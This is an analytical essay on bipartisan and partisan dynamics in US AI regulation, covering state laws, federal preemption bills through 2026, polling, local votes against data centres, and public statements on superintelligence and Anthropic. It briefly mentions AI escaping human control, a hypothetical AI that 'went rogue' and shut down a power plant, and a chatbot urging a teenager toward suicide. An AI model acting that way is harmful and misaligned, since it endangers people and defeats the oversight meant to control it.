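Jacobson and colleagues describe four choices that can trigger a partisan dispute over a new issue:

- how advocates define the problem
- which policy tool they propose
- who takes part in the debate
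- which existing field of policy they place the issue in

Idaho's House Bill 118, passed in 2019, concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Reformers hoped judges would use these estimates instead of requiring cash bail.

Supporters of the bill first defined the problem as racial bias. One representative denied that the software was biased, and a spokesman for defence lawyers said that money bail was unfair in practice while bias in the software was only theoretical. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then began to stress secrecy, which legislators could object to without taking a position on race. He argued that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor.

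The original bill required proof that the software was "free of bias", but legislators disagreed about whether anyone could provide this, and the sponsors removed the requirement. The final law instead gave the public access to documents about the software, with no exception for trade secrets.

The most important participant was the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail and lose business when judges release people without it. Its director helped draft the bill, so Republicans heard an established industry asking for regulation. A computer science professor also testified, and in the survey both parties ranked academics second among those worth listening to on AI's ethical effects.

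Finally, supporters moved the bill out of criminal justice, which often divides the parties, and presented it as a bill about government use of AI. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, which eventually passed unanimously.

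Jacobson and colleagues call this kind of move "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem consists of the politicians, officials, lobbyists and experts who usually deal with a subject, along with their established ideas and disputes. AI touches so many subjects that its advocates can often choose the subsystem where they expect the least resistance. Merck in effect chose badly when it took the HPV vaccine to state legislatures instead of leaving it to health officials.

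The other laws show what happened when advocates made different choices.

| Law | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Give the public access to documents about pretrial risk software | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Tell job applicants that AI will analyse their video interviews, and get their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Report applicants' race and ethnicity if AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | A small group of Republicans opposed |
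| Colorado, 2021 | Test insurance pricing for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Pause purchases of facial recognition by police and schools, and regulate its use | Republicans divided |

In Colorado's 2021 debate, insurers and chambers of commerce faced twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and no academics testified. In 2022, six academics supported the facial recognition bill. Only a trade association and Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, testified against it. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the academics helped win Republican votes.

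But the bills also had different targets, since the 2021 law regulated private companies and the 2022 law restricted the government. Individualists who object to interference in business may gladly limit what the police can do, regardless of who testifies. Idaho's law also restricted government use of AI. Illinois's 2019 law is the exception, since it regulated private employers and still won support from both parties, but it required very little of those employers.

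### Why agreement became harder

Jacobson and colleagues think bipartisan agreement narrowed for three reasons. AI became linked to issues on which the parties already had firm positions, such as racial discrimination. AI companies, which had often left lobbying to their customers, became better organised. Legislators moved from requiring simple notices to writing more demanding rules.

Some of the early agreement may have been shallow. Democrats could support a notice requirement as a first step, while Republicans could support it because it cost businesses little and implied that the state approved of their using AI. The two sides would then have voted for the same bill while disagreeing about whether more regulation should follow. One Illinois Democrat warned that notices might give employers cover without preventing discrimination.

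This explanation fits Illinois, where opposition appeared once legislators asked for data on race. Colorado moved in the other direction within a year, from a party-line vote to a mixed one. The case studies end in 2022, so Jacobson and colleagues infer the later narrowing from other events rather than measuring it.

The survey is also weak evidence that the parties agreed. Its response rate was about 2%, and legislators who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in the subject. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all legislators. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the margin of error for a gap between the parties is 16 to 18 points. The 29-point gap over formal regulation is therefore probably real, but the true gap over AI's risks could easily be much larger than the 6 points measured.

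The study also covers only enacted laws, so it leaves out bills that died in a partisan fight. A Republican legislature like Idaho's cannot pass a bill without Republican votes, so any AI law from Idaho must have had Republican support. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see cases where the triggers prevented a law, and that their results describe how partisanship affects bills that succeed.

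### From a ten-year ban to a bargain

Federal preemption is a national law or order that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have preempted state regulation of AI for ten years. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* describes how senators then softened this moratorium. Under their version, states could regulate AI, but those that did would lose federal money for broadband and for adopting AI.

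In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The vote probably overstates opposition to preemption, because some senators may have given up the moratorium to help the rest of the bill pass. In November, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but that effort also failed.

Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report that he directed David Sacks and the White House science office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. A leaked draft had also directed the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to challenge state AI laws. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so officials must persuade a judge that each law they challenge conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal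 law. A general block on state rules needs an act of Congress.

The White House published its framework in March 2026, at the same time as Senate Republicans released a proposal. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House wanted to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules but would let states keep some powers. The senators' plan included a programme to study loss of control over advanced AI.

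In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page bill offered audits of the leading AI companies in exchange for a pause on state laws (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In July, they introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By September, senators were negotiating their own bill (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

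| Date | Proposal | State laws it would block | Federal rules it would create |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Laws regulating AI, for ten years | None |
| November 2025 | Addition to the defence bill | State AI regulation; no official text | None announced |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" standard |
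| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws on AI development, for three years | Audits of leading developers twice a year |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Laws on the catastrophic risks it covers | Audits, safety frameworks and incident reports |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | A duty of care and power to block unsafe models |

Supporters of preemption first offered states nothing in return, but within about a year they were offering substantial federal rules. One likely reason is that the defeats of 2025 showed that preemption could not pass alone. Other factors may also have contributed, since public concern about AI was high and the White House began to consider mandatory safety tests in spring 2026.

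States kept legislating in the meantime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had just passed a safety bill for the most advanced models when Obernolte and Trahan published their draft. Trahan told reporters in June that "something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before, but that a law still looked some way off. Congress had not passed one by early December.

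### Who opposed preemption, and why

The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that studies marriage, family life and child welfare, was mainly concerned about children. It argued that the moratorium would block a Utah law against advertising by mental health chatbots, laws requiring AI companions to disclose that they are not human, and bans on AI-generated child pornography. Both Republican and Democratic states had laws at risk, so conservatives could defend state regulation without defending a Democratic programme.

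The National Parents Union made a similar argument in March 2026 against H.R. 7757, a House bill that its backers presented as protecting children online. In *NPU POLL* (2026), the group called the bill a "sweeping federal preemption package" that would replace stronger state laws. Supporters and opponents of preemption both presented their position as the one that protected children, and subsystem shopping is harder when rivals choose the same policy area.

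Unions were concerned for workers because a ten-year moratorium would have blocked new state rules on how employers use AI, including stricter versions of Illinois's hiring laws. Tech Times reports that unions and consumer advocates also opposed the June 2026 draft, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours even though Trahan had helped write it.

Others cared about keeping power in the states. "We think the states should continue to lead on AI protections," said Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". A federal ceiling would prevent states from demanding more than Congress does, such as four audits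 a year instead of two, while a federal floor would allow it.

Safety groups thought the federal rules were too weak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes one as saying the June draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A group with this view might accept preemption if the federal rules were strong enough, but a committed defender of states' rights would still object.

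These differences did not matter while the only question was whether to reject a moratorium, because each group only had to prefer existing law to the proposal and could do so for its own reasons.

### What the Institute for Family Studies polls show

The institute has polled Americans on preemption several times since June 2025. It campaigns against preemption, so its choice of questions deserves scrutiny, but it publishes their wording and used the polling firm YouGov for its 2025 surveys.

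*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports the results by party of a June 2025 poll, which asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports a November poll by the same organisation, which asked 1,000 voters about "adding a provision to a military spending bill" that would block states from regulating AI. The NDAA is the annual defence bill.

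| Poll | Group | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, ten-year block | All voters | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| | Trump voters | 23% | 44% | 33% |
| | Harris voters | 14% | 65% | 20% |
| November 2025, defence bill | All voters | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| | Trump voters | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| | Harris voters | 14% | 70% | 16% |

The institute's "3-to-1" headlines describe the whole sample. Trump voters opposed preemption by less than 2 to 1, and about a third were not sure. The institute also wrote in its November summary that majorities "across parties" rejected preemption, but only 43% of Trump voters did.

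Neither question mentioned any argument for preemption or the possibility of federal rules. The November question may also have put off people who dislike adding unrelated measures to a defence bill. Still, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 50% of Republicans opposed the moratorium and 31% supported it, a 19-point margin close to the 21 and 18 points among Trump voters in the institute's polls. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online, so it isn't neutral, but wording alone is less likely to explain similar margins from two groups that asked different questions.

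The institute's September 2025 poll is much less informative about preemption. In *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, 2,000 adults chose whether Congress should prioritize preventing state laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or protecting children from harms "such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Among Trump voters, 89% chose protecting children, as did 95% of Harris voters. Congress could pursue both goals, and hardly anyone would rank industry growth above children's safety, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would judge a national law that did both.

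### State power and the party that holds it

In January 2026 Toscano and Stone reported a larger national survey of almost 6,200 people, with extra respondents in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. About 62% of voters thought states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home.

In an experiment within the survey, each participant learned that a Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress held one of three randomly chosen positions on AI: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. Participants then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties with their own voters.

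Republican-leaning voters' views on preemption differed by where they lived. In the states where Trump did best, they turned against Republican candidates who supported it, while in the most Democratic states they favoured such candidates. Toscano and Stone attribute the difference to local politics. One possible reason is that preemption would protect Republicans in a Democratic state from rules written by Democrats, but would stop Republicans in a Republican state such as Tennessee from making their own. Their support for states' rights would then depend partly on who runs their state, much as trust in federal regulation of AI has depended on who is president.

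The result for Democratic states is uncertain because none of the six states with extra respondents is reliably Democratic, so fewer Republicans from Democratic states took part. It also conflicts with Toscano and Stone's claim that "absolutely no pro-AI positions" help politicians, since a Republican seeking a nomination in a Democratic state might gain by supporting preemption. Toscano and Stone rightly advise caution about what people say would change their vote.

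### The case for one national standard

Companies release an AI model across the country at once. If states set different tests, a developer must either meet all of them or withdraw from some states, and the strictest large state may in practice set the rules for everyone. Supporters of preemption think this slows American companies in their race with China. They also say small companies suffer most because they can't afford lawyers in fifty states.

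Voters have some sympathy with this argument when they hear it. Toscano and Stone showed people a statement by Sacks, without his name, about cutting red tape and helping American companies win, and 35% agreed while 21% disagreed. Calls for caution received more support, but the institute's questions about preemption might have produced closer results if they had included this argument.

National rules also have a safety rationale, because a dangerous model can harm people far from its developer's state, so one state's weak rules can endanger everyone. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and weapons experts who can test for threats that a state regulator may not understand. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act argue for uniform standards on audits, incident reports and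 catastrophic risks, with heavier duties for larger developers.

All of these arguments support having federal rules. They give less support to blocking state laws before federal rules exist, which is what the moratorium would have done. They also apply better to the most advanced models than to chatbots for children or hiring software, where a state can regulate how people use a product within its borders.

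A national ceiling is also risky because AI changes faster than Congress legislates. If the federal tests become outdated, states that cannot add their own must wait for Congress to amend the law. An expiry date like the three-year limit in the June draft reduces this risk, although a later Congress could extend it.

LawAI, a legal research institute, thought Congress should not pass the June draft, but it would welcome a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. It called the draft a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, accepted real regulation, and Trahan, who wanted more oversight, accepted limits on the states.

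### Did the opponents agree on anything to build?

The FRONTIER Act offered opponents of preemption better terms. Its sponsors spent seven weeks revising it and limited the block on state laws to catastrophic risks that the bill itself regulates. States would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI.

Groups that had all criticised the June draft disagreed about the new bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, also supported it. Its policy director, Nat Purser, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement on Capitol Releases. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill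 still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

The narrower preemption bill would leave state child-safety laws in place, so child-safety campaigners have less reason to fight it, but they would gain little from it. AI safety groups have the most at stake because the bill would mainly block state laws on catastrophic risk, such as Illinois's. They have to decide whether federal audits are worth more than states' freedom to go further.

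A coalition that blocks a law can be much wider than one that passes a law, because its members need to agree only that the proposal is worse than the status quo. Supporters of a law must agree on which harms to cover, who enforces the rules, how severe the penalties are, and whether states can add to them. Adding a clause for each group may not help, since a worker-protection clause that wins over unions could lose Republican votes. Passing a law is even harder in the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill that a majority supports.

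Voters seem closer to agreement than the campaigners who speak for them. In the Common Sense Media poll, 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, so people can oppose preemption and still want national rules. In Toscano and Stone's January survey, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and 76% wanted employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Some 69% would penalise a company whose AI system "went rogue" and shut down a power plant, and 70% would penalise one whose chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. People who want to protect children and people who fear misalignment could both support a liability law.

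Safety testing is popular too. In May 2026, the institute asked 1,000 Americans about the White House's proposal to test AI systems before release. *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters supported it. The two groups were equally supportive when the institute asked about tests for national security and family well-being without mentioning the White House. The 11-point gap therefore looks like the effect of an elite cue, in which voters judge a policy by who backs it, although the questions differed in other ways.

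Voters may agree on a goal but disagree on a law to achieve it. The institute asked about these ideas separately and did not ask voters whether they would give up state laws to get them. A conservative parent might support federal testing and liability but reject both if they meant losing Utah's chatbot law. The preemption polls have the opposite weakness, because pollsters asked about losing state laws without offering anything in return. A poll on the actual bargain would describe the federal rules and state powers together and randomly vary how much each side gives up.

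The November 2026 midterms will give Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, changing who bargains over preemption. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but describes a federal standard as possible. Trump can still veto bills, so a new law will almost certainly need support from both parties. If people's views on state power depend on who governs, Democrats may become more willing to accept a federal ceiling they help write, and Republicans in conservative states may become even less willing to accept one.

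## Data-centre votes and joint statements across party lines

The opponents of federal preemption could work together because they only had to agree to reject a proposal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on an action but not on the reason for it. For example, the judges on a court may all find a prison sentence too long, even if one thinks prison should deter crime and another thinks it should reform the criminal.

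Two attempts to unite people over AI have drawn support across party lines. In November 2026, voters in both Democratic and Republican areas rejected data centres, the large buildings of computers that run AI and other online services. In October 2025 and again in November 2026, people with little else in common signed joint statements about advanced AI.

### Agreeing on an action without a shared reason

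In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to AI policy. They hope to unite researchers who worry about AI's present harms with those who worry about its long-term dangers. They recommend such an agreement when nobody is likely to settle the underlying dispute soon and a practical problem needs urgent attention. They admit that calling AI urgent is itself a judgement some people would contest.

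Limits on military AI are one of their examples. One supporter may want to protect civilians now, while another fears what much more capable weapons could do later. People could also support rules against hidden manipulation because companies already exploit their users, or because a future government might use the same tools to make its own values permanent.

Stix and Maas also cite the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists agreed on concrete policies, built links with politicians and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about a 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology specialists quarrelled in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to involve politicians in the technology's responsible development. These cases illustrate the argument but don't prove it, since the United States and the Soviet Union had their own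 reasons to want a treaty.

Partners in such agreements who have never discussed their reasons don't know how far their agreement extends, so it may collapse when a new question arises. Acting quickly may also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to prefer a different policy. Stix and Maas are most critical of agreements on vague principles such as "responsible AI development", which hide disagreements without producing a policy.

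### The votes of 3 November 2026

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states. Other outlets counted about 40 to 45, but they agree that the industry won only once. That win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of some 940 people, where about 75% of voters rejected limits on large industrial projects, according to Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data centres.

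Janesville, Wisconsin, is in a county that voted for Kamala Harris in 2024. After a plan for a data centre on a former General Motors site failed, residents voted on whether to require a referendum for any development there worth more than $450 million. Schulz (2026), in *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*, reports that 62.82% voted yes. Cathy Erdman, a volunteer with two community groups, said many residents felt the city had been slow to respond to their concerns, and that the measure would make local government more accountable. Business groups replied that the site already needed $30 million of environmental cleanup and that the uncertainty of a referendum would drive investors elsewhere.

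Voters in Piqua, Ohio, banned data centres and removed three city commissioners from office, as Ali (2026) reports in *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*. Piqua is in a county that voted for Trump by more than two to one. Wilmington is in another strongly Republican Ohio county, and its city leaders asked voters to rezone four parcels of land for data centres. About 80% voted no, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

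Voters across the country gave mostly practical reasons. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists the water, electricity and land that data centres use, and the noise from their cooling systems and generators. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that people nearly always brought up utility bills and data centres when he knocked on their doors. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control and the economic effects of AI.

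People with different worldviews can interpret the same vote differently. Mahoney sees the results as part of a long struggle against environmental racism, because data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. That history can hardly explain the ban in Piqua, a mostly white city, where the removal of the commissioners suggests anger at local officials. An egalitarian who objects to unfair pollution and an individualist who distrusts the city council can both vote for a ban.

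The form of the vote also made agreement easier, because a ballot question about a data centre has no party label and people could oppose one without deserting their party. Fortune (2025) noted that the Trump administration had made AI infrastructure a priority, but areas that had voted for Trump still rejected data centres. Cues from political leaders may matter less when people can judge how a project affects their own street and electricity bill.

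These results probably exaggerate national opposition, because campaigners tend to seek a vote where a project has already angered people. More than half of the measures began with citizens rather than officials. But polls suggest that opposition is also broad elsewhere. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, reports that about seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, up more than 30 points in under a year. In a Bowling Green State University poll, 71% of Ohio respondents favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

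### Would the same voters support AI safety?

Mentioning AI seems to have made little difference to the results. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, voted no in an advisory vote on whether the council should approve data centres to power AI. Four townships elsewhere in Illinois asked about data centres in general, and between 74% and 83% voted no. The places differ in other ways, but if fear of AI itself were a strong motive, one might expect more opposition in Joliet than in the townships.

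Developers can also address many of the voters' objections without making AI any safer. A company that pays for its own power supply, recycles its water and builds quieter cooling systems might satisfy people who worry about bills and noise, but its data centre could still be used to train a model that its makers cannot control. Pollsters could measure how many opponents have wider concerns by asking whether they would still reject a data centre that caused no local problems.

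The bans do little to control AI directly. They require no safety tests, and a company that cannot build in Piqua may be able to build in another county. If enough places refuse data centres, companies could run short of computing power and AI development could slow. City Journal says local opposition has blocked or delayed projects worth tens of billions of dollars. Someone who fears losing control of AI might welcome the delay, but it would help only if people used the time to make AI safer.

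Of the reasons people oppose data centres, distrust is the most likely to carry over to AI safety. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also campaigns for federal AI rules, told Schulz that voters were tired of learning about data centres "way after the fact". People who want to know what a company plans to build near their homes may also want to know what its models can do. But nobody has shown that people who voted against data centres became more likely to support safety tests.

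Data centres may become a partisan issue. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers". After the election, the Democratic senator Ed Markey joked that technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Republicans such as Josh Hawley have also criticised data centres, so the parties have not taken clear sides. But if Democrats make opposition to data centres part of their national programme, some Republican voters may become less willing to join them.

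### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably.

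The signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names. Signers could see superintelligence as dangerous for different reasons. A scientist might fear human extinction, while a populist might fear rule by a few technology companies.

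The sentence proposes a definite action, but lawmakers would have to answer several questions before they could turn it into a law.

| Wording | What a law would have to settle | Where supporters might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | Which systems to ban, and how to recognise one before anybody builds it | A low threshold would stop useful research, while a high one might come too late |
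| "Broad scientific consensus" | Which scientists count, and how many of them must agree | Some supporters may distrust universities, and others company researchers |
| "Strong public buy-in" | Whether a poll, an act of Congress or a referendum would be enough | Supporters may trust different institutions to speak for the public |
| "Prohibition" | Who inspects companies and punishes violations | Nationalists may reject an international agency that others consider essential |

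The condition about scientific consensus would also be hard to meet in practice, because scientists usually learn whether a machine is safe by testing it, and the prohibition would stop anyone from building this one. Supporters could reply that engineers must show that a nuclear reactor's design is safe before they build it, and that testing weaker AI systems would provide some evidence. Even so, signers might disagree about whether to demand near certainty or accept a small risk.

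Enforcement could divide the signers too. Populists and civil libertarians who signed because they fear concentrated power might object to an agency strong enough to stop every company.

It is hard to trace any policy to the statement. Representative Greg Casar called for a similar ban in September 2026, but he may have reached that position independently, and Congress had not passed a ban by early December. But the statement showed that prominent people on the left and right would publicly support stopping a technology, which is a stronger commitment than telling a pollster that AI should slow down.

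### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though it warns that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

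Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures on the statement within a week. The signers included Maxime Fournes, who runs the campaign group PauseAI Global, and Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Bill McKibben, a climate campaigner, also signed, as did Joe Allen, the Bannon ally who had called AI systems "algorithmic immigrants". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports that CAIS's director, Dan Hendrycks, said members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

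The wording helps to explain this range. The signers say that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape control and builds the technology anyway, but they do not assert the danger themselves. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can therefore sign, since they need only believe that Anthropic's conduct contradicts its words. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI will destroy humanity, could sign without changing his mind.

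Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a different reason for signing. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, published under the pseudonym So8res (2026), he says that AI company leaders admit a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity, but defend building it by saying they can do so more safely than competitors. He is unsure whether that can ever be right, but thinks anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary.

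People who would vote differently on almost any AI bill can both endorse the phrase "self-serving regulation." CAIS accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, which matters to people who want strict rules. A supporter of rapid development might instead object that Anthropic wants rules smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

Anthropic's draft bill shows how quickly details cause arguments. The company had sent the draft to a few congressional offices, and someone leaked it in October 2026. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it put ideas the company had already published into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it was a bad sign that Anthropic would offer such terms even as a starting point for negotiation. He described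 the draft as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He was not sure it was better than passing nothing, because it would have blocked so much state law.

Critics could also object that the statement might help less careful companies. According to its introduction, Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but the statement singles out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, written before the statement appeared, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. If that describes Anthropic, criticism may push it to improve, but may also send customers and staff to companies that take fewer precautions. Some signers also have business interests. Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded another, xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

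CAIS's complaint about weaker pledges has a similar difficulty. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause development unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models. A company that pauses alone may only let competitors overtake it. But the public had been able to hold Anthropic to the old commitments, and the change gave the company more freedom just as competition was increasing.

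The statement had no visible effect on the share sale, which went ahead the next day and raised more than $81 billion. Investors had little time to reconsider. The statement could still influence later decisions by employees, customers or legislators, but nobody had documented such an effect by early December.

### Why some agreements survive the details

The local measures came closest to what Stix and Maas recommend, because voters approved specific rules. Four Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while five, including Piqua, banned all of them. Janesville instead gave residents a vote on large developments at one site. Supporters in each place had to agree on a single text, which they could tailor to a project they already knew about.

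Agreement is harder when one rule has to cover many places. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for large data centres in June 2026, but Maine's governor vetoed one. An Ohio group now wants to put a ban on large data centres into the state constitution in 2027. Kasler (2026), in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, reports that record turnout in November has made this harder, because Ohio bases the number of signatures a campaign needs on the votes cast in the last election for governor. The campaign will also have to defend one definition of "large" in towns that have chosen different limits.

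Supporters of AI safety cannot avoid this problem by letting each town write its own rule. A state ban on superintelligence would not protect residents from a system built in another state, and a national ban would leave other countries free to continue. The signers of the October 2025 statement would therefore have to agree on much more than the voters of Piqua did. The signers of the November 2026 statement have even more left to agree on, because rejecting Anthropic's "attempt to amass power" could mean refusing to buy its shares, breaking up the company, or passing a law that half of them would oppose.

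Negotiators can agree on a law without resolving all their disagreements. For instance, they could require independent tests of the most powerful models without deciding whether extinction or corporate misconduct is the main reason for them. But they would still have to settle details like those that divided opponents of preemption over the FRONTIER Act.

### A majority in favour of AI

Supporters of AI can build coalitions across party lines too. City Journal proposes one based on work by the polling firm Echelon Insights, which sorted Americans into seven groups by their views on 13 industries. These groups reflect opinions about technology, energy and finance, so they are not the same as worldviews. The coalition would unite the four groups in the table and leave out the other three, which make up 40% of voters.

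| Group | Share of voters | Net favourability of AI | Largest possible share of the group with a favourable view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive Deployers, mostly young and more often men | 13% | +84 | 92% |
| Center-Right Abundance, mostly Republican | 17% | +56 | 78% |
| Center-Left Abundance, suburban graduates | 12% | −6 | 47% |
| Passive Youth, young and more often women | 18% | Not given; sceptical but not deeply opposed | Unknown |

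City Journal adds up the first three groups to get 42% of voters, and hopes that many of the Passive Youth will turn this into a majority. That total counts everyone in a group as a supporter. The last column shows the highest share that each net score allows, which assumes that everyone has an opinion. A score of +56, for example, means at most 78% in favour and 22% against. On these figures, people in the first three groups who already view AI favourably make up at most

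0.13 × 92 + 0.17 × 78 + 0.12 × 47 ≈ 31%

of all voters. Some people in the other groups must like AI as well, but the plan still depends on changing many minds.

To persuade sceptics, City Journal argues that AI gives ordinary people abilities that used to be expensive. In the largest field study it cites, customer-support workers with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. The least experienced workers improved by 34%, while the best hardly improved. If this pattern is common, AI could help people who lack training or money compete with those who have them. But the study measured how much workers did, so it doesn't show whether employers will need as many of them.

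City Journal calls its programme "diffusionism", which means putting AI into as many hands as possible. This would also be an incompletely theorised agreement, because its supporters would join for different reasons. A centre-right voter might value the freedom to start a business, a centre-left voter might hope to weaken dominant companies, and a young person might want more control over their own life. City Journal calls data centres the hardest immediate test, because AI needs them and most people don't want one nearby. It suggests offering communities visible local benefits, which may persuade people worried about bills but not people who distrust the companies making the offer.

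City Journal lists licensing schemes among the harmful results of public hostility, but 86% of adults in the Quinnipiac poll favoured mandatory safety standards. City Journal's most enthusiastic groups make up 30% of its respondents. If both polls describe the same public, at least 16 of those 30 percentage points are people who want such standards. A campaign to spread AI that also opposed safety standards could therefore lose more than half of its base.
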